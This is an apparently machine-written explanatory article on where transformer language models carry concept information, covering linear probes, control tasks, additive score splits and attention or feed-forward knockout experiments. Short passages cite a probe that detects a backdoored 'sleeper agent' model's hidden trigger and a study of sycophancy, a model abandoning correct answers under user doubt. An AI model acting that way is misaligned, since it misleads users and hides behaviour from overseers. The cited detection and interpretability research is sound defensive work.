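# Testing Where Language Models Carry Concept Information by Removing Attention or Feed-Forward Components

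## Background: how a transformer layer works and what a probe reads

Component-removal experiments on language models test which part of the network supplies the information that a concept is present in a text. A concept is any property a researcher can label, such as the tense of a verb or the sentiment of a review. The researcher switches off, blocks or freezes one type of component over consecutive layers, then checks whether the concept is still readable from the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers have two main types of component. Attention sublayers move information between words, and feed-forward sublayers transform the information at each word separately. Researchers usually read the concept with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the activations.

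### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector. This starting vector, the embedding, has 512 entries in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in large models. From then on each position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at one position as

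x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Layer l receives the vector x(l−1). Its attention sublayer outputs a(l), and its feed-forward sublayer outputs m(l). After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Nothing in the update overwrites x(l−1). Applying it layer after layer therefore gives a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat as central to this kind of analysis:

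x(l) = x(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(l) + m(l)

The vector at any depth is the embedding plus everything the sublayers before it have added. In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the vector after the last layer is the sum of the embedding and 96 sublayer outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Sublayers exchange information by reading from it and adding to it.

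The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that modern models apply just before each sublayer reads the stream, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains. If we treat the scaling factor as a constant, we can fold the step into the neighbouring weights. This simplification is mostly harmless, but the factor depends on the whole vector, so deleting one large term from the sum changes how strongly later sublayers read all the others.

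### Why only attention moves information

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work side by side. For position i, each head assigns a weight to every position j up to and including i, and the weights sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, passed through a matrix of its own:

head output at i = Σ (weight of j for i) × x_j × W

A mask sets the attention weights of later positions to zero, so information flows only forward through the text. The feed-forward sublayer, unlike attention, uses only the vector at position i. It multiplies that vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, specifies that this network is "applied to each position separately and identically".

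The prompts "She hated the film. It was" and "She loved the film. It was" end in the same token. If each word is one token, "was" is also at the same position in both, so it starts with the same vector. A feed-forward sublayer returns identical outputs for identical inputs, so even a hundred of them in a row would leave the two final positions identical. Only the sum over positions inside attention can carry the difference between "hated" and "loved" to "was". *RadixMLP* (2026) uses the same property to save computation, since prompts with the same opening have identical feed-forward inputs and outputs over that opening, whatever follows.

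Only attention moves information between positions, but both attention and feed-forward sublayers can transform it. A head's attention weights determine where it reads, and its matrix determines what it reads there and what it writes at the destination, so a head can read one feature and write another. When a position attends to itself, attention alters the vector without moving information between positions. Feed-forward sublayers can also add information that no token in the prompt states. In "Beats Music is owned by", a feed-forward sublayer at "Music" has access to other positions only through what attention has already brought, but its weights may hold facts about the company that it can add to the stream.

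In the standard layout, the feed-forward sublayer takes x(l−1) + a(l) as input, which includes the attention output of the same layer. Some models run the two sublayers in parallel, so both take x(l−1) as input. GPT-J has this design, and so do the Pythia models, according to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). The update equation is the same in both layouts, but altering a(l) changes m(l) only in the standard one. In the parallel layout, the first feed-forward sublayer it affects is the one in layer l+1.

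### The linear probe and the probe score

To train a probe, a researcher collects prompts with known labels, runs the model on them and records the activations at a chosen layer and position. For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe consists of a direction w and a threshold. A prompt's probe score is the projection of its activation x onto w, which is the dot product w · x when w has length one. A score above the threshold counts as "present". Accuracy is the share of held-out prompts whose scores fall on the correct side of the threshold.

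Suppose that the residual stream had only two dimensions and that a probe for negative sentiment had the direction w = (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold 2. For the final position of the two film prompts, one layer might give these invented numbers:

| Term | "hated" prompt | Score | "loved" prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding x(0) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Attention output a(1) | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (0, −0.5) | −0.4 |
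| Feed-forward output m(1) | (2, −0.5) | 0.8 | (1, 0.25) | 0.8 |
| Residual stream x(1) | (4, 1.5) | 3.6 | (2, −0.25) | 1.0 |

Because the stream is a sum and the probe is linear, the score splits exactly into one contribution per component. The gap of 2.6 between the two prompts' scores comes entirely from attention. The feed-forward outputs are different vectors with the same projection onto w, so they add the same amount to both scores.

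This split describes only the intact run. If attention were removed in the standard layout, the feed-forward sublayer would receive (1, 0) instead of (2, 2), and its output would change by an amount that the table does not contain. We therefore can't calculate the first prompt's score without attention as 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4.

Scores can also change without affecting accuracy. If a change to the model moved the two scores from 3.6 and 1.0 to 2.4 and 1.9, the gap between them would shrink from 2.6 to 0.5, but both prompts would still fall on the correct side of the threshold and accuracy would stay at 100 per cent.

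One can find a probe direction without training a classifier by subtracting the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built this way in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The detector separated prompts containing the trigger from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 99 per cent, which may be enough for a safety filter. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

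### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising. If word identity is easy to recover from the activations, a probe for parts of speech may just learn a list in which "dog" is a noun and "sing" is a verb. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned every distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45 that the real task uses, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. They then trained the same kind of probe on the random tags. Since no grammar links the words to these tags, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

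The results, from an older recurrent model named ELMo, support using simple probes. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 per cent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Accuracy on real tags alone would not distinguish the two. Even the linear probe memorises a good deal, as its 71.2 per cent on random tags shows.

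Selectivity can be hard to interpret. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for inflection (past tense, plural and so on) and for a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". Probes for inflection had a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. Probes for the base form had an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers of English models, but their selectivity was near zero. Li and Subramani attribute this mostly to surface correlations. Part of the result probably comes from the measure itself, because finding a word's base form is close to a lookup by word and so resembles the control task.

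*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection by questioning the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection seems right to me because activations that preserve word identity make any fixed assignment of labels to words easier to learn, so control accuracy reflects the activations as well as the probe.

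Random tags per word also make little sense for a concept that belongs to a whole prompt, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers have to find the shortcut a probe could use in their own data and build a control for it. For example, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

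### Four meanings of "the concept is carried here"

Even a highly selective probe leaves open what a researcher means by saying that some part of the network carries a concept. The statement can make any of four claims:

- Write: a component computes the concept from other information and adds it to the residual stream.
- Transport: an attention sublayer brings the concept from a position that already holds it to one that does not.
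- Retain: the residual stream preserves the concept from layer to layer, without any component having to add it again.
- Use: later components, and eventually the model's output, depend on the concept.

In the film example, a feed-forward sublayer might write negative sentiment at the word "hated", and an attention head in layer 12 might copy it to "was". The sentiment might then stay in the stream until layer 20, where the model uses it to make "terrible" more likely than "wonderful" as the next word. Alternatively, the head might copy only the identity of the word "hated", and a feed-forward sublayer at "was" might write the sentiment there. A probe at "was" in layer 20 could give the same score in both cases.

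A successful probe shows that the concept is linearly readable at one layer and one position. This supports retention better than it supports other claims, but only partly. Successful probes at every layer from 12 to 20 are equally consistent with a stream that preserves the concept and with components that keep erasing and rewriting it. Preservation is the natural default because information in the stream persists until some component removes it, though Elhage and colleagues report hints that some heads and feed-forward neurons erase what others have written. A failed probe shows even less, because the concept may be present in a form that no single direction captures.

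Only attention moves information between token positions, so if a probe at "was" distinguishes the two film prompts, attention must have moved something there. The probe does not show at which layers this happened, or whether attention moved a sentiment that had already been computed or just the identity of a word. Geva and colleagues similarly distinguish where information propagates from where it is located. To study which sublayers write the concept, one can train probes on their outputs, but a sublayer whose output contains the concept may only be repeating what was already in the residual stream.

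Probes provide the weakest evidence on whether a model uses the information they read. Belinkov attributes this to the procedure, since researchers train the probe after the model, and the probe's success has no connection to the model's task. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with it. Measurements during training also suggest that a concept's readability can diverge from its relevance to prediction. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked 12 concepts over the training of two Pythia models. For several of them, probe performance rose to a plateau, while the sensitivity of the model's prediction error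 to the concept's directions peaked and then declined.

More probing data would not close these gaps. A probing dataset varies the prompt, which changes the outputs of all the sublayers together, so no comparison within the dataset isolates one of them. Millière and Buckner adopt an account of causation that requires such isolation: X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. For a language model, this means keeping the prompt the same, altering the output of one type of component, for instance by removing it, and measuring again. The probe score can be the measurement when the claim is about writing, transport or retention. A claim about use requires changing the concept itself and measuring the model's output, because no part of the model receives the probe's score.

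## Locating a concept by probing alone

The simplest way to look for a concept without intervening is to train one probe per layer and plot accuracy against depth. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, did this for sycophancy, which in their study means giving up a correct answer when the user doubts it. In Gemma-3, an open model with 4 billion parameters, probe accuracy on the residual stream was already high in the early layers and peaked at 99.6 per cent at layer 15. This shows where sycophancy is easiest to read, but not which layer added the information. The usual refinements only partly fix this.

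### Accuracy curves and the retention problem

Since the residual stream is a running sum, each layer's input includes what earlier layers wrote. Suppose layer 5 writes a concept along the direction w and no later sublayer adds anything along w. Then w · x(20) = w · x(5) for every prompt, and the probe from layer 5 works just as well at layer 20. A new probe trained at layer 20 could learn w again, so it should do at least as well, even though layers 6 to 20 added nothing along w.

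Finding the layer where probe accuracy peaks doesn't help much in locating a concept. Accuracy can fall after the peak because later layers add unrelated information that makes the two classes harder to separate, without any component removing the concept. And when accuracy is already 99.6 per cent, it can barely rise, even if another component contributes more.

Probing at one point per layer cannot separate the contributions of the attention and feed-forward sublayers. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa, 2026) criticizes layer-wise analysis in general for combining the two contributions into a single update. In the standard layout, one could also probe the residual stream between the attention and feed-forward sublayers, but those readings would still include everything carried over from earlier layers.

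### Measuring the rise instead of the level

One way to correct for retention is to plot the change in probe score from one layer to the next, since a layer that adds nothing then gets a value near zero. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) does this for a retrieval task with 10,000 synthetic prompts, each 16,000 tokens long and belonging to one of eight classes. It trains a probe at the final token after every layer and plots the accuracy at layer l minus the accuracy at layer l−1, which it calls the "incremental layer contribution". *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) similarly takes the steepest single-step rise in the probe score as the point where the stream aligns with the concept.

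Accuracy is a poor unit for such differences because a layer gets a contribution of zero if it widens the gap between two classes that the probe already separates perfectly. A rise in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the layer may only have converted information already at that position into a form that a linear classifier can read.

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, replaces accuracy with a distance that has no ceiling. Let μ₊(l) and μ₋(l) be the mean activations of the positive and negative examples at layer l, and let V₊(l) and V₋(l) be the variances within each class, summed over all entries of the vector. The separation is

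S(l) = |μ₊(l) − μ₋(l)| / √(½ (V₊(l) + V₋(l)))

Velocity is the change in S from one layer to the next, after smoothing over three layers. Coherence is the share of the total variance, with both classes pooled, that lies along the direction of greatest variance. A concept allocation zone is the stretch of layers around a peak of S, bounded by the low points on either side.

Across 35 models and seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and credibility, a concept had 2.2 zones per model on average. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the separation for temporal order peaked at layer 4 and again at layer 12. A search for the single best layer would have missed one of these peaks, so the method describes how readability develops better than the accuracy curve does.

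Probing alone is a much weaker way to find the component responsible, as Henry explicitly says. The measures are the same whether attention or feed-forward sublayers wrote the concept information. The zones also cover every layer by construction, and for the concept of causation in GPT-2 XL a single zone spans all 48 layers. A zone's prominence score does not predict how much an ablation there matters. Ablations in some high-scoring shallow zones had negligible effects, while ablations in some lower-scoring deep zones reduced separation by about 30 per cent. Because the denominator of S includes variance in every direction, separation can also fall when later layers add unrelated variation and leave the concept untouched.

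The causal evidence for the zones is partly circular. The distance between class means defines a zone, and the main test removes the direction joining those means and then measures the drop in the same distance. A behavioural pilot that avoided this circularity found no difference between peak layers and matched control layers. None of the seven predictions Henry fixed in advance was confirmed. One was that concepts form in a consistent order across architectures. This looked well supported in the first version of the paper, which reported a median rank correlation of 0.473. The second version recomputed the correlation as 0.05, although another way of choosing each concept's main zone gives 0.43.

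Joining the layers into one curve is also a problem, because the concept's direction changes between them. Henry's companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), compared the direction at the start of a zone with the direction at its end for 493 combinations of concept and model. The mean cosine was 0.285, where 1 would mean no rotation and estimation error alone would give about 0.97. Probes at the two ends therefore read largely different directions, and a rise in the curve between them does not measure how much the layers wrote along either one. Directions from just after a zone outperformed directions from its peak in 341 of the 493 cases. However, they beat directions from control layers at matched depth in only 263 cases, which is indistinguishable from chance, so the improvement came from probing later and not from the end of the zone in particular.

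### Probes on attention outputs and feed-forward outputs

One can compare the two types of sublayer by training separate probes on their outputs, a(l) and m(l). Each vector contains only what one sublayer computed at one layer, because these outputs don't accumulate over depth. Genadi and colleagues' feed-forward probes on Gemma-3 peaked at 97.3 per cent accuracy near layer 10. They probed attention heads one at a time, and only a small subset in the middle layers reached high accuracy. Studies of emotion such as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) also examine the two outputs separately. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), probes on the stream, the attention outputs and the feed-forward outputs all reached their ceiling by the final layers.

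If sublayers mostly pass on what they receive, probes should be highly accurate everywhere. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the same design as the smallest GPT-2 and found that three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear map of the state it received. A concept that is linearly readable before such a map will usually be readable after it, which is another form of the retention problem.

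A probe trained separately on a component's output also learns its own direction, which may differ from the one the residual stream's probe uses. In the film example, a probe trained on the two feed-forward outputs could separate the prompts perfectly, even though those outputs contribute nothing to the gap in the residual stream's probe score.

Genadi and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they steered the model by adding a probe's direction to its activations during the run. Steering selected attention heads raised Gemma-3's accuracy after the user's challenge from 42.6 to 53.6 per cent. Steering the feed-forward output along its own highly accurate probe direction lowered accuracy to 39.6 per cent, while steering it along a random direction gave 45.1 per cent. The comparison somewhat favoured attention, because the heads were chosen by searching the whole network and trying different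 numbers of heads. Steering also tests whether adding a direction changes behaviour, not which component normally writes that direction.

### The additive split of a probe score

A better accounting keeps one probe and asks how much each sublayer adds to its score. Because the stream is a sum, the split in the film example extends to a probe with direction w at any layer L:

w · x(L) = w · x(0) + Σ w · a(l) + Σ w · m(l), with l running from 1 to L

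The second term is attention's total and the third is the feed-forward total. To split the average gap between positive and negative examples, replace every vector by the difference between its two class means, written Δ:

gap = w · Δx(0) + Σ w · Δa(l) + Σ w · Δm(l)

This split avoids three faults of the accuracy curve. It counts each write once, at the layer where it happens, so retained information no longer inflates the late layers. The score also has no ceiling, and the direction stays fixed. For a signal that separates nonexistent entities from real ones, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports totals of +42.3 for feed-forward components and +7.5 for attention.

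The split is exact if the probe reads the raw stream and the model normalises only the inputs to its sublayers. The original transformer and similar designs normalise the stream itself after each addition, so the stream is no longer a plain sum. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) therefore gives different formulas for the stream depending on where a model normalises and whether its sublayers run in parallel.

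Even in a modern model, the probe may read a normalised vector. The score is then roughly w · x / σ, where σ measures the overall size of x. Dividing each component's term by the σ of the intact run still gives contributions that add up, but they no longer predict the effect of removing a component, because removal also changes σ. Suppose the stream is (4, 3), w is (0, 1), and normalisation scales vectors to length one. The score is 3/5 = 0.6. A component that wrote (4, 0) contributes nothing to this score, but removing it leaves a stream of (0, 3) and raises the score to 1.

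In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for the scores that GPT-2 Small assigns to the correct next token. They compared each attention head's share of the score under a fixed σ with its true effect, which is the change in the score when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and recomputed σ. The two differed by 49 per cent of the true effect on average. The difference was zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without normalisation. The error may be smaller or larger for a given probe, but a probe on the raw stream avoids it.

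### The write decomposition in "From Stories to Features"

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, applied the split to many concepts. They had language models write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as admitting an error and hiding it, and took the difference in mean activation between the two sets of stories as the concept's direction. For 259 pairs in three models, they broke each direction into its embedding, attention and feed-forward parts, which added up to the original vector to within 1 per cent.

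They divided each projection by the squared length of the concept vector, so that a value of 0.1 means that a sublayer supplies a tenth of it. Along the concept's final direction, the median feed-forward write was negative in the middle of every model and then turned positive:

| Model | Number of layers | Layers with negative feed-forward writes | First positive layer after them |
|---|---|---|---|
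| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 9–18 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 5–14 | 15 |
| gemma-2-9b | 42 | 15–22 | 23 |

In Qwen3-8B, the middle feed-forward sublayers shrink most directions, and concept directions less than most, so the negative values are not evidence of a mechanism that specifically erases the concept. Scherbakov and colleagues tested this by nudging a sublayer's input along a direction and measuring how far its output counteracted the nudge. At layer 10, the median response was −0.19 for concept directions and −0.34 for random ones. The middle sublayers also shrank the situation shared by the two stories in a pair almost exactly as much as the contrast between them.

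The result also depends on the projection direction. In Qwen3-8B, the feed-forward writes at layers 19 to 21 are positive along the concept's final direction but negative along its direction at the layer of each write. Both numbers are correct, so a split between attention and feed-forward contributions needs to specify which layer the probe comes from. Without this, a statement that feed-forward sublayers "add" a concept at layer 20 is incomplete.

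Scherbakov and colleagues used the writes alone to predict the layer at which adding the concept vector would change the generated text most. Their predictions were within one layer of the measured optimum in all three models. This supports using the decomposition to choose where to steer, but it doesn't establish which type of sublayer the concept depends on.

### Contribution size and causal weight

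Even an exact split can be wrong about which components the gap depends on. Suppose attention carries only the identity of the word "hated" to the position of "was", in a direction at right angles to w, and a feed-forward sublayer at that position then writes the sentiment along w. Attention's share of the split is zero, but removing attention at every layer would close the gap completely, because only attention can carry the difference between the prompts to "was".

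The opposite error arises when one component cancels another's output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) showed that some later components in a four-layer model clear directions that earlier ones have written. If attention adds 5 to a score and a feed-forward sublayer then clears it by adding −5, the split contains two large contributions. But removing attention would leave the feed-forward sublayer with nothing to clear, so the score might hardly change.

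Cancellation on this scale seems to be normal. Oskin split the score of the predicted token among individual feed-forward units and attention channels in 18 models. The contributions against the token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Totals for whole component types can hide this cancellation, because they may be small differences between large opposing sums.

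Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, directly compares size and causal effect in an unusual architecture. An ordinary transformer adds every earlier output to the stream with a weight of one. Block attention residuals, a design from 2026, instead give each sublayer a learned weighted average of the embedding, summaries of completed blocks of layers, and the block in progress. The weights sum to one, and anyone can read them during a run.

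Javadov used a 28-layer model with 0.6 billion parameters and 200 prompts that asked it to look up a value in a short list. To ablate a source, Javadov set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to one, and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. For the inputs to the feed-forward sublayers, the results were:

| Source | Average weight | Fall in log-probability after ablation |
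|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Block in progress | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| Most recently completed block | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.083 | −0.19 |

The embedding had less than half the weight of the block in progress, but removing it had five times the effect. Nearly all of that effect came from the first third of the layers. This may explain part of the mismatch, because the weights are averages over depth, while damage to an early layer's input affects everything computed from it. As a control, Javadov ran the same ablations on an ordinary model of the same size whose routing weights followed a fixed schedule. Removing the embedding from that model's feed-forward inputs had almost no effect, so the procedure alone doesn't produce the result.

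A routing weight does not exactly measure a source's contribution to a probe score, because it leaves out the length and direction of the vector it multiplies. The evidence also comes from one small model and one synthetic task, on which the model chose the right answer out of four only 54 per cent of the time. Because the ablation redistributes the missing weight, it tests how much the model relies on a source. A source whose removal does not hurt performance may still carry information that the others can replace.

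## Removing attention or feed-forward outputs over a band of layers

In a sublayer knockout, a researcher removes the outputs of either the attention or the feed-forward sublayers over several consecutive layers, then measures the readout again. Unlike the additive split of a probe score, the result includes how every later component responds to the removal.

### The procedure

The researcher first chooses a token position i, a component type, a band of layers and a later layer L at which to take the readout. With a probe score as the readout, the experiment goes as follows:

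1. Run the intact model on a prompt and record w · x(L).
2. Run the same prompt again. At position i, replace a(l) with a vector of zeros in every layer l of the band. To test the feed-forward sublayers, do the same with m(l) instead.
3. Compute everything else as usual, so that later sublayers receive the altered residual stream.
4. Record w · x(L) again. The drop is the intact score minus the new one.
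5. Move the band up by one layer and repeat, until the band has passed layer L.
6. Repeat for the other component type, and average the drops over many prompts.

If the band runs from layer s to layer e, the stream at its upper edge is

attention removed: x(e) = x(s−1) + m′(s) + … + m′(e)

feed-forward removed: x(e) = x(s−1) + a′(s) + … + a′(e)

The primes mark outputs that may differ from the intact run, because the remaining sublayers compute them from a changed input. The term x(s−1) remains in both cases, so a knockout doesn't delete what earlier layers wrote to the stream. A concept that was already in the stream below the band can pass through the band.

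If the researcher reads the concept at the same position i, the damage stays at that position. Earlier positions never attend to i, so their vectors are the same as in the intact run. Attention sublayers above the band can still copy information from them to i.

Zeroing a(l) removes the information position i gets by attending to itself as well as what it gets from other positions. Zero is the simplest replacement value, but some researchers use an average output or the output from another prompt instead.

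### A worked example

For example, a single layer in the standard layout might receive an embedding with a probe score of 0.5. Attention adds 1 along the probe direction. The feed-forward sublayer reads this output and adds three times as much, so the intact score is 4.5.

| Run | Embedding | Attention | Feed-forward | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | |
| Attention zeroed | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
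| Feed-forward zeroed | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

In the additive split, the feed-forward sublayer contributes three times as much as attention, but removing attention lowers the score by 4.0, while removing the feed-forward sublayer lowers it by only 3.0. Both results are correct. Attention has a direct effect of 1 on the score and an indirect effect of 3, because the feed-forward sublayer has nothing to triple when attention is removed. The feed-forward output counts towards both drops, so they sum to 7 even though the two sublayers added only 4. The drops are therefore not shares of the score, and it would be wrong to say that attention accounts for 4.0 of the 4.5.

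A knockout can also give a smaller number than the additive split. Suppose that an attention sublayer in the next layer writes 2 along the probe direction whenever the score it receives is below 1. In the intact run it writes nothing. If we zero only the first attention sublayer, the score falls to 0.5 and the second one raises it to 2.5, so the drop is 2.0 instead of 4.0. Zeroing the feed-forward sublayer still lowers the score by 3.0, so the ranking reverses again. The drop returns to 4.0 only if we zero both attention sublayers.

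In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the predicted token's score with the drop in that score after ablating the layer. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution. It would have been at least as large if ablation only did further damage downstream. When they ablated attention in layer 18, for example, attention in layer 20 contributed more than before. Some later feed-forward sublayers, which normally lower the predicted token's score, also lowered it less. This effect is usually called self-repair, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews later work that attributes it partly to layer normalisation.

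### Why a band, and how wide

Self-repair is one reason to remove a band of layers instead of a single one. If a sublayer in layer 20 would compensate for the loss of one in layer 18, a ten-layer band can remove both, although layers above the band can still compensate.

Components may also do their work jointly. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied this in the opposite direction, by restoring outputs instead of removing them. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restored the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 XL at the subject's last token to their intact values. Restoring several adjacent layers together had a larger peak effect than the sum of restoring them one at a time:

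| Layers restored together | Peak effect relative to the sum of single layers |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. Several layers may together perform a computation that none of them performs alone, or the restored layers may stop corrupted information from flowing through the band. They warn that using a band can make a weak localisation look strong, and they recommend trying single layers first. These ratios may not hold for knockouts, but the worked example shows that knockout effects don't simply add up either, so we can't divide the drop from removing a band among its layers.

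A wider band usually produces a larger drop but makes it harder to tell which layers are responsible. Ten layers are about a fifth of GPT-2 XL's 48 but more than a third of GPT-J's 28. Neighbouring ten-layer bands share nine layers, so if the drop changes between them, either the layer that left the band or the one that entered it could be responsible. With a readout at layer 40, only five layers of a band that starts at layer 36 can affect the readout, so the drop will tend to shrink near layer 40 whatever the concept.

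Bands that include the first layer need separate treatment. *First Attentions Last* (2025) removed attention layers one at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In Llama 2 7B, removing the first layer worsened prediction by up to 7.9 times as much as removing later ones. Zhang and Nanda report that the first feed-forward sublayer of GPT-2 similarly has a large influence on the output whatever the task. A large drop in the lowest band may therefore come from a general breakdown of the model. An easy check is to compare it with the drop in the band that starts one layer higher.

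### Feed-forward sublayers at the subject of a fact

Geva and colleagues ran the original experiment of this kind on factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used only prompts that the model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. They intervened at the last token of the subject, here "Music", because it is the only subject token that can attend to the whole name. By blocking attention instead of removing outputs, they confirmed that the end of the prompt gets most of its information about the subject from this token.

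They projected the vector at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary rather than training a probe. The projection applies the same map that the model uses to turn its final vector into next-token probabilities. They then looked at the 50 highest-ranked tokens, which for "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

The attributes rate is the share of these 50 tokens that appear in a list of words related to the subject. Each list comes from up to 100 retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs. Paragraphs that don't mention the subject by name are discarded, as are common words and very short tokens. The lists for GPT-2 XL contain 1,154 tokens on average, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, so tokens drawn at random would give a rate of about 2 per cent.

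In the intact models, the rate at the subject's last token rises through the layers to almost 50 per cent. Little of this comes from the embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, averaging the embeddings of a subject's tokens gives a rate of only 4.1 per cent, and using the best single token of each subject gives an average of 19.3 per cent.

Geva and colleagues then zeroed the output of one sublayer type at this position for ten consecutive layers and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Removing early feed-forward outputs cut the rate by about 88 per cent on average, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30 per cent. These are relative falls, so a starting rate of 50 per cent would drop to about 6 per cent without the feed-forward outputs and stay above 35 per cent without the attention outputs. The pattern was similar at other readout layers and in GPT-J, where they measured the rate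 at layer 22. GPT-J runs its two sublayers in parallel, so the result doesn't depend on whether a feed-forward sublayer receives the attention output of its own layer.

This is good evidence that early feed-forward sublayers write the attributes, or at least something later layers need to produce them. A probe at layer 40 could not have separated the two sublayer types this way. Geva and colleagues also looked at the feed-forward weight vectors that contributed most to the stream. For "Beats Music", one such vector in layer 20 promotes "Technology", "Apple" and "iPod". They found such cases by hand and did not measure how common they are.

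The smaller drop for attention is harder to interpret. GPT-2 splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and the last piece alone doesn't identify him, so attention has to bring the rest of the name to that position. Even with ten layers of attention removed, about thirty others below layer 40 can still do this, and the earlier pieces of the name are intact. I therefore conclude only that no stretch of ten attention sublayers is essential here. The experiment doesn't show whether the model could add the attributes with no attention at all.

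The readout also limits the result. Geva and colleagues note that the vocabulary projection only approximates the information in a vector, especially in early layers. A knockout might leave an attribute in the stream in a form that no longer lines up with the output vocabulary, so the attributes rate would fall even though a newly trained probe could still find the attribute. However, the projection isn't trained, so it can't memorise labels as a probe can. The attributes rate also counts any word related to the subject, so the 88 per cent figure may not apply to a probe for a single defined concept such as sentiment.

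### Attention at the end of the prompt

The model gives its answer at the last token of the prompt, and there Geva and colleagues found a larger role for attention. They projected the attention output and the feed-forward output of each layer onto the vocabulary, and checked whether the highest-ranked token was the model's eventual answer. They call such a match an extraction event. The table gives the percentage of queries with at least one extraction event:

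| Output | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| Feed-forward | 31.3 | 41 |

These figures come from intact runs, so, like probes on sublayer outputs, they don't show whether attention selects the answer or only copies one that was already prominent at the subject. Geva and colleagues checked how highly the subject's own vector ranked the answers that attention extracted. In GPT-2 XL, the average rank was only about 1,000th, so attention must have selected those answers from many other candidates.

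They also tested whether extraction depends on the attributes that accumulate at the subject. When they fed subject vectors from early layers into the later attention sublayers, the extraction rate fell by up to 50 per cent. The model seems to build up information at the subject position mainly with feed-forward sublayers, and then to extract the requested attribute at a different position mainly with attention.

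*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found a related pattern for questions with several answers, such as the cities of a country. Feed-forward sublayers mattered in early layers at the subject and in late layers at the last token, while attention contributed most in the middle layers at the last token. Testing feed-forward sublayers only at the last token would therefore miss their early contribution at the subject.

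### Feed-forward knockouts at image and answer positions

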